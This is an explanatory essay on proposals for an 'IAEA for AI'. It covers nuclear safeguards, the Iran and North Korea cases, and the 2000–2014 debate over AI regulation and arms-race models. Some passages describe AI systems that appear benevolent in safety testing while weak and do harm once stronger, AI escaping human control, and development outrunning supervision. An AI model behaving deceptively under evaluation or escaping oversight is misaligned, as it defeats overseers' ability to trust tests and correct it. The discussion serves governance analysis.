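# An International Agency for AI: The Early Dismissals and the Safety Institute Network That Followed

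## What the IAEA does and what counts as oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of it. Some researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies want an international body to oversee the development of such systems. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) sets out the usual worries: a government could use an advanced model to develop biological weapons or cyberweapons, or a system could become powerful enough to escape human control. A race between countries adds to both dangers, because the competitors may build such systems before scientists know how to control them. States could agree to slow down together, but each would want proof that the others were complying.

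The usual model for a body that supplies such proof is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked organisation that promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. Its history bears on whether an inspecting agency can change what the inspected party does or can only measure what that party lets it see. Any AI agency would face the same question.

### From declaration to referral

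The IAEA dates from 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force. Its task under the Statute is to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy while making sure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. A Board of Governors from 35 member states makes the main political decisions, and a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, runs the staff. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) traces how inspections grew from covering only research reactors to covering every nuclear facility in a state.

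The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, caused most of that growth. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members without weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection measures for detecting nuclear material diverted to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may leave with three months' notice.

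Each state then signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, which turns the general duty into a routine. The state first declares how much nuclear material it holds and where, and hands over design information for each facility. After that, the operator of each facility keeps books on its material much as a bank does on cash, and inspectors check them with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

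Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, so its books should show 110 kg. If the closing measurement finds 109 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last measurement, and a camera over a storage pond records any movement of fuel. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". When inspectors return, they check the seals and recordings, measure material themselves, take samples for laboratory analysis and compare the building's layout with the declared design.

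All of this concerns sites that the state has declared. To find secret sites, the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services, as Baker explains, and it follows up on suspicious sites. It follows up far more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement that widens what a state must declare and makes inspections politically easier. Britain's version, which the UK government (2018) published, covers the location and output of certain uranium mines and the destination of exported uranium that is not yet pure enough to make into fuel. Britain's duties are narrower than those of a state without nuclear weapons because it is a recognised nuclear power.

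Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can find the state in non-compliance, call on it to remedy the breach, and report it to the UN Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and recommend that the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, suspend the state's membership rights. Heavier measures, such as economic sanctions or the use of force, are up to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The permanent members are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

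### Counting in significant quantities

To judge how large a loss matters, IAEA inspectors use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, according to a table that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces.

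Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

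Iran's stockpile shows how the unit works. The IAEA estimated that before June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6). Dividing by 25 gives 10.6 significant quantities, the source of the press figure of ten potential weapons. At this enrichment, a significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium. For reactor fuel at 4%, it is 1,875 kg (75 ÷ 0.04), which would be much harder to remove unnoticed and would need much more enrichment for use in a weapon.

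The unit is a planning figure that allows for losses in processing, and some critics think it is too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reprints estimates that a technically skilled state could build a 20-kiloton weapon, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, with 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium. If that is right, a state could divert less than one significant quantity and still have enough for a bomb. Measurement error is another problem at large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone could not rule out a theft there, which is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

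Even so, nuclear material suits this kind of control unusually well. Baker writes that obtaining it is the hardest step in making a weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit detectable radiation. Inspectors can concentrate on the few kinds of plant where material could become usable in a weapon, chiefly those that enrich uranium, make fuel or separate plutonium from spent fuel. Accounting for the material is possible because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time.

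Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that inspectors can establish large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed on whether Iran had decided to build one.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA failed to detect the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while the programme ran partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. This failure led to a stronger safeguards system under the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. Baker found no known major failure of detection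 in states under the stronger system, as of 2023. That is a good record, though it covers only governments that agreed to the extra scrutiny.

IAEA inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to see two further sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after the agency caught the false declaration.

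Iran's case has run for more than two decades, and for part of that time the system worked roughly as its designers intended. After secret nuclear sites were exposed in 2002, the IAEA investigated, and in 2006 its Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions. Negotiations led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and the deal gradually broke down.

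On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

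The Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026) noted that the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto its decisions. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that eight days later the two countries vetoed the renewal of a UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. The Council still met on Iran's nuclear program in October, over Russian and Chinese objections.

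Iran's ambassador to the agency told the Board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a statement published by the British government, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical or safety reason kept inspectors away. Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

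As of 19 November 2026, the inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. Their only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site but cannot check. It normally aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but it has not measured this material for some 17 months. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

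The agency had found and reported the breach, but it could not make Iran answer. The states that used force acted without the Council and left the inspectors knowing less than before. Wasil similarly writes that the IAEA inspects, weighs evidence and makes recommendations, while enforcement depends on what individual governments want, above all the great powers.

### Five steps from information to enforcement

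People who call for an "IAEA for AI" can mean anything from an office that collects reports to an inspectorate that can shut down a data centre. A five-step scale helps distinguish these meanings.

| Step | What the institution can do | The IAEA's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receiving information | Collect reports from developers or states | Strong: NPT members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and facilities |
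| 2. Testing | Examine what others give it or let it see | Strong: it measures material and analyses samples in its own laboratories |
| 3. Setting standards | Write down what counts as safe or acceptable practice | Broad, but its nuclear safety standards are mostly advisory |
| 4. Verification | Check, with evidence the checked party does not control, whether that party is keeping a commitment | Strong for declared material while access lasts; weaker for secret sites, especially without an Additional Protocol |
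| 5. Power to stop or punish | Halt an activity or impose a penalty | Slight: it can withdraw its own help and suspend membership rights |

Testing and verification are easy to confuse because both involve experts and instruments, and the chemistry may be the same. They differ in who chooses the evidence. In testing, a plant operator brings a canister to a laboratory and asks what is in it. To verify, inspectors go to the storage site, pick the canister themselves and check it against a seal that the operator could not have replaced.

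For AI, evaluation capacity means the staff, tools and methods to test a model once its developer has given access. Oversight is the power to obtain information from a developer or state and to require a change in what it does. By that definition, the IAEA has about half of the powers needed for oversight. It has a legal right to information, but the power to compel change belongs to the Security Council and to governments. In Iran, even the legal right has been of little use without the state's consent.

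The first three steps can exist without the last two. Under a voluntary agreement, a company may send a government reports on its models, lend it one for testing and welcome its published guidance, but it can stop whenever it likes. Even if the testers' findings are correct, the company can still release the model unchanged. Institutions also don't have to take the steps in order. A regulator may have the legal power to fine a developer but employ nobody who can test its models.

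## 2000 to 2010: the first calls for an AI agency and the case against them

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics might lead to human extinction. He included machines as intelligent as people in robotics, and thought computers could be powerful enough for such machines by 2030. Over the next ten years a small number of technologists and lawyers argued about whether any authority could stop or supervise this kind of research.

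### Joy's plan for relinquishment

Joy saw two differences between these technologies and nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes once, but a robot or an engineered microbe might copy itself and spread. Building a bomb also required, at least for a time, rare materials and secret information, while a small group might be able to misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but Joy wrote that ideas need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them.

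His answer was relinquishment, or deliberately giving up the development of a technology. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. But he did not list the research that should stop, which left a large gap because a treaty has to define what it forbids. He wrote of limiting technologies "that are too dangerous" and the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge", and he thought people would first have to agree on what future they wanted.

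Joy's precedent was the decision by the United States to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States did so because the weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for hostile states or terrorists to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made giving them up a treaty obligation.

Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable. He argued that the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. In 1945 the two were fairly easy to separate, because governments could do the military research in national laboratories, and weapons tests and radioactivity were easy to detect. There is no such clear separation when companies develop robots for the market. Joy therefore wanted verification "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale", covering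 computer networks as well as physical sites. He expected companies to resist, and suggested new legal protection for their intellectual property in return for openness. Scientists would follow a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so badly harmed them personally. Joy named no body to run all this, although he recalled that the United States had proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, a plan the United Nations never adopted.

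Biological weapons were a poor model for verification. The convention has no inspectors and no means of enforcement, as Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, pointed out, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the trade secrets of biotechnology companies, which was the very obstacle Joy had foreseen. (Hughes wrote that the United States left the convention itself, but it left only the negotiations.)

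Most of the early replies were sceptical. The Register (2000), a technology news site, described Joy's verification scheme as impractical but his idea about intellectual property as interesting. In *Promise and Peril*, Ray Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, answered that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, argued that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people.

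The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle put this objection in numbers, in an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said that if a ban is 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% will develop the technology instead. The objection holds if a single violator could cause the disaster without much delay, but a ban might still be worthwhile if the violator would need decades longer than the people who obeyed it would have.

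### Hughes, Posner and Hibbard

A few writers thought relinquishment was hopeless but still saw hope for regulation. James Hughes, of Trinity College in Connecticut, argued in 2001 for state agencies and global cooperation, and set out a fuller scheme in his 2007 chapter. He thought bans would fail because the same technologies promised cures and cleaner industry, and because countries would need the research to defend themselves against those that cheated. He also thought voluntary codes and national export controls could only buy time.

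Hughes wanted global rules and agencies with the power to verify compliance and punish violations with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. His agencies would reach the top of the five-step scale. He regarded bodies like the IAEA as the only real progress in controlling such technologies, "and that slight", and thought the new ones would need even more invasive monitoring.

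AI was his hardest case. Biological research happens in a laboratory, however small, but he called the idea of a facility "completely irrelevant" for AI. Surveillance would have to cover the world's information networks. He suggested that the groups that fight computer viruses could work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for software that had begun to act on its own will. Intelligence services could also read scientific publications to find researchers whose work might become dangerous.

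Hughes acknowledged that an inspected party can always deceive such a system. He wrote that neither the United States nor Russia had accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites in their arms treaties of the early 1990s, and that the United Nations had been unable to make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate with inspectors. He thought only a worldwide political movement could force governments and companies to give way, and that the agencies had to exist before the threats appeared. He conceded most of the practical points that opponents of an agency would make, but still wanted one because he saw no other choice.

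Richard Posner, an American federal judge, made a narrower proposal in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). A federal board would review research projects in certain fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Its authority would cover only the United States. Posner thought that dedicated efforts to address AI risk could wait while researchers gathered more information.

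Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called for a regulator of AI itself. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Singularity Institute ignored politics. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small non-profit that hoped to build a safe superintelligence. Its original name refers to the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change the world in ways no one can predict.

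He worried about who would own the machines. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, which only governments and wealthy organisations could afford, while individual researchers worked on $5,000 desktops. A company would design its AI to pursue profit, and a government would design one to pursue political and military power. To make AIs protect everyone's interests, he wanted a strong public movement to push governments to regulate, with "an agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations". He compared the rules to those on unsafe cars and pollution, so he seems to have had a national regulator in mind. Hibbard (2006) raised treaties three years later, suggesting in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that they could govern intelligent weapons.

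In the same message, Hibbard complained that an upcoming conference on superintelligence had no speaker who favoured government regulation, and recommended Hughes. Hughes (2006) replied that Hibbard was another obvious choice, and agreed that the regulatory approach had received too little attention.

### The Singularity Institute's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had set out its position two years before Hibbard's critique. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. Near the end he rated three policies. He gave regulation and relinquishment a minus sign and gave a plus sign to "selective support", by which he meant speeding up the technology one prefers.

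His first argument against regulation was that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the safety problem. A review board would impose whatever guidelines it found plausible. It could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but it would also interfere with all the more competent ones. He expected politicians to favour rules that sounded absolute but that he considered unworkable, such as laws of robotics that no machine could override.

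Yudkowsky also thought nobody could verify compliance. A nanotechnology guideline might require a self-copying device to encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, and an inspector could check that fairly easily. With more effort, an inspector could also check whether an AI project had used some of the design features he recommended, but that would not show whether the programmers had understood them. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into clean, separate parts. A programmer who doesn't grasp modularity can write code that only looks modular. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI and also let a court check compliance objectively.

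This objection is to the content of rules, and it would apply even if every government cooperated. It is weaker against a rule that aims for less than guaranteed safety. A duty to report a project's existence, for example, doesn't require the inspector to understand the design.

He attacked Joy's use of the word "we" in arguing for relinquishment. He wrote that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, he could imagine the United States and most other countries adopting a policy against AI. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of states outside the agreement, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone hoping to halt progress in computing itself first try getting the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

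Yudkowsky also expected a failed ban to do harm by pushing projects out of public view, stopping researchers from openly sharing ideas about safety, and giving the lead to groups that cared less about the danger. He wrote that blocking development makes sense only if a delay of a few years is worth having the technology appear first among those who ignored the ban. The length of the delay would depend on how much money and equipment AI takes, which nobody knew in 2001.

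Yudkowsky (2003) replied to Hibbard's critique within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger came from people doing it by accident. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason, because enough computing power might let people create an AI without understanding what they were doing. He listed six assumptions he found in Hibbard's proposal and rejected them all, including that AI would improve gradually across society, with no single system suddenly racing ahead, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He added that he might treat the whole question as ordinary politics if officials could understand and measure what mattered.

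Later that month Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard replied on 29 May 2003 that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. His reply was honest, but it gave the agency no specific rule to enforce.

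The exchange ended in a dispute about trust. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. Yudkowsky then said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's own design, which relied on reinforcement learning (training by reward), because it was "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that such a ban would bring safety "by eliminating intelligence". Both feared unsafe AI, but they could not agree on this regulation, and a government agency in 2003 would have had to choose between them without any advanced system to test.

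In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government, and whether the institute planned to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. The institute's approach of selective support might produce one safe system, but it gave nobody the power to stop an unsafe one, unless the safe system did so itself.

The institute's 2010 paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues) argued in one sentence that the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. But its list of useful research included ways for countries to cooperate on AI and to avoid an arms race won by whoever gives up the most safety for speed.

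### McGinnis's case that a treaty is a "nonstarter"

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made the most systematic argument against a treaty in these years. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) discussed both AI weapons and "strong AI", roughly what others call AGI. He argued that relinquishment is meaningful only once lawyers have turned it into specific prohibitions, and then asked who would obey them.

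He first ruled out the United States giving up AI alone, because he thought hostile states would then have more reason to develop it and the world would lose the protection of American power. He said a global agreement would meet the same obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea showed how hard it was to persuade hostile states to give up a source of strength and prestige. He added that international institutions could not even verify a ban on nuclear weapons. That goes too far, since the IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration, though the country still built a bomb afterward.

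McGinnis argued that AI would be much harder to verify than nuclear weapons, for two technical reasons. First, building a bomb involves relatively few technologies, while there are many ways to develop strong AI and researchers would probably discover more, so a treaty that covered the known methods might miss later ones. Second, a bomb requires large facilities and the resources of a state, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage". Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it, and it might become cheaper still.

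McGinnis also argued that governments would not give up AI because computing had become central to national defence. The US military had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007, and its research agency DARPA was spending billions of dollars on projects that depended on ever more computing. Private companies also had reason to continue, since AI had profitable uses in far more fields than nuclear technology did. He concluded that a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents.

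McGinnis argued that Joy's oath would fail for similar reasons. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's fears, governments would not let others keep it, and industry would tempt the rest with money. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not easily predict which discoveries would bring strong AI closer. For these reasons, McGinnis called verifying a global treaty a "nonstarter", even if the treaty covered only AI weapons.

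Some of his premises describe the technology as it stood in 2010, and technical progress could make them false without any change in politics. Others describe what states want.

| Premise | Kind | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Many technical routes lead to strong AI | Empirical | One method pulls far ahead of the others |
| A garage or a college can do the research | Empirical | Progress comes to depend on expensive equipment that few own |
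| International bodies cannot verify even a nuclear ban | Empirical | A good record of detection where inspectors have access |
| AI gives armies an advantage that states will not give up | Incentives of states | Governments come to fear the technology more than they fear each other |
| Rogue states will refuse or cheat | Incentives of states | Penalties or rewards large enough to change their choice |
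| A state cannot enforce a ban on its own residents | Mostly empirical, since it leans on the garage premise | The work becomes costly and visible enough for police to find |

McGinnis wrote that prohibitions would fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics", which left open the possibility that they could work later. He relied most on the garage premise, which supported both his doubts about inspectors abroad and his doubts about police at home. The decade's writers also disagreed about this premise more than any other. Hughes envisioned no facility to inspect and Yudkowsky foresaw a hacker in a basement, but Hibbard expected computers worth billions of dollars, which is much closer to the data centres where companies now train the leading models.

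The premises about incentives can still hold after such a change. If only a few wealthy organisations can build advanced AI, inspectors know where to look, but the governments behind those organisations may still refuse to let them in.

McGinnis wanted the American government to pay for friendly AI. He doubted that officials knew enough to list the requirements for a safe system, or could define the goal clearly enough to award a prize for reaching it. His model was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review proposals and choose those that promised both to advance AI and to include proper safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

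This set him apart from the Singularity Institute, which he read as wanting government not to interfere. He thought public money could give friendly AI the momentum to beat less friendly versions, and that the resulting systems might help find ways to contain the others. He admitted that this was not guaranteed to succeed, but he thought it was enough, partly because he considered the danger manageable. In his view, an AI would have no inborn urge to dominate, and programmers could correct mere indifference to human welfare.

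His plan is hard to reconcile with his premise that small groups can build strong AI cheaply in a garage. If they can, a rival without safeguards could overtake the subsidised projects. A grant agency can attach conditions to its own money, but it has no authority over a company or an army that doesn't apply.

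## 2011 to 2014: inspection, arms races and the surveys' verdicts

McGinnis took the failure of nuclear disarmament as a sign that an AI treaty would fail too. A year earlier, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) had examined how similar the two cases are. Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, was concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which software at least as capable as skilled humans designs its own successors too quickly for people to deliberate or supervise. Some authors wanted regulation to slow the field down, but their critics replied that countries would compete for the research, and some pointed to the failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

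### More to gain than from a nuclear treaty

Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison in a 2011 extended abstract. They concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

Part of the gain is military. Armed drones do not upset the balance between major powers, they wrote, because a country with older weapons can still deter an attacker. An intelligence explosion could upset it by speeding up the invention of everything else. A state that reached one a few months before its rivals might be many generations of technology ahead by the time they followed, and might then be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. Leads of months or years seem to be historically normal. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the second and third had help,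 since Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project and British scientists had taken part in it.

The other part of the gain is protection from accidents. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when somebody uses it, whereas advanced AI might cause a catastrophe while its makers are still developing it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, considered whether a test explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their rough calculations showed that this was extremely improbable. The episode therefore doesn't show whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk to everyone. Shulman and Armstrong feared they would not. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of finishing first would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to trade safety for speed. A competitor could give its AI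 more computing power to think faster or run many more copies, which would speed up progress but leave people unable to supervise the work in detail.

They also warned that many AI systems could appear benevolent during safety testing, while weak, and do great harm once stronger. This is a problem for any inspectorate, even one with full access, because a good test result may be poor evidence of how the system will behave later.

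But an agreement would also require governments to give up some of the benefits of AI's civilian uses to reduce a distant and unfamiliar risk. Each small advance in AI brings economic and humanitarian benefits that far outweigh its immediate drawbacks. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. They saw more promise in an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety measures and shared the benefits among all the powers.

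Such an agreement would still need inspectors. A bomb programme uses rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. They wrote that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so checking compliance would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers across the whole territory of every member state. The IAEA can concentrate on a few kinds of plant, but an AI agency would have to know what a country's programmers were doing at work. According to a comment in the online discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Shulman's earlier paper apparently suggested lie detection as one way to do this. The commenter doubted that governments would tolerate it.

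Enforcement has a further problem that does not arise with nuclear weapons, because a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too strong for anyone to punish afterwards. Sanctions would then be no deterrent. Detection would help only if it came before the breach had succeeded, and North Korea's case is not encouraging on this point.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if the first advanced AI systems caused no disaster but gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else and take the later steps slowly. This might solve the enforcement problem, but the world would first have to survive the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. It would also have to trust the winner, and the same abstract lists permanent totalitarianism among the possible results of a national monopoly.

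Whether the larger gain outweighs the harder enforcement depends largely on what governments believe about an intelligence explosion. Governments that expect one have good reason to accept inspectors in their laboratories, while those that consider the idea far-fetched would see only lost business and foreign access to their code. In 2011 hardly any government had a view on this.

### A model of the race

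The abstract announced a mathematical model of such a race, and in 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published one. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
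- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, skimping on safety gains a team little.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

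Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

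*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 1, which means both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. With five teams at full enmity, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

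The model gives different results when teams know more. If they know everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety depends on the gap between them: *s* = gap / *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third. At full enmity the leader's average safety is therefore one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. The formulas in the paper give these results for two teams with µ = 1:

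| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In this model ignorance is safest, which is awkward for an agency whose reports tell each country how far the others have got. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share more information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keep it to themselves otherwise, although they noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They also thought the real world in 2013 was close to the first row of the table, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

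An inspector could, however, report on safety instead of progress. If the two teams at full enmity promise each other complete safety and keep their word, each wins half the time without a disaster. Their average payoff is then 0.5, twice the 0.25 they get at the equilibrium. But if one team secretly cuts its safety to about 0.82, it wins two thirds of the races and its payoff rises to 0.54, while the honest team's falls to 0.33. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 12%. Both teams would be better off with an enforced agreement, but neither can trust the other to keep it unless someone checks.

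The paper mentioned agreements of this kind, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, as ways to lower both enmity and the number of teams. Its model leaves out much of a real race. The teams choose their safety level once and cannot react as the race goes on, and every team has the same enmity towards every other. The percentages depend on the value chosen for µ, which nobody knows how to measure, so they show whether each factor raises or lowers the danger but do not forecast its actual size.

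### Secret programmes and an "AGI Sputnik"

The economist James Miller described in *Singularity Rising* (2012) how unchecked suspicion could lead nations to race to build superintelligence. He saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. The first country to build an obedient superintelligence could immediately shut down its rivals' projects, so countries might hurry even if they knew that haste could produce a machine that destroyed the world.

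Miller wrote several speeches for an imaginary American president to give to his generals. In one, the Chinese programme consists of twenty software engineers, too few for the CIA to penetrate, and the American programme is just as small. The president has considered letting each country monitor the other's work, but he expects both to cheat by showing a sham project and doing the real work in secret. He orders his team to go faster instead.

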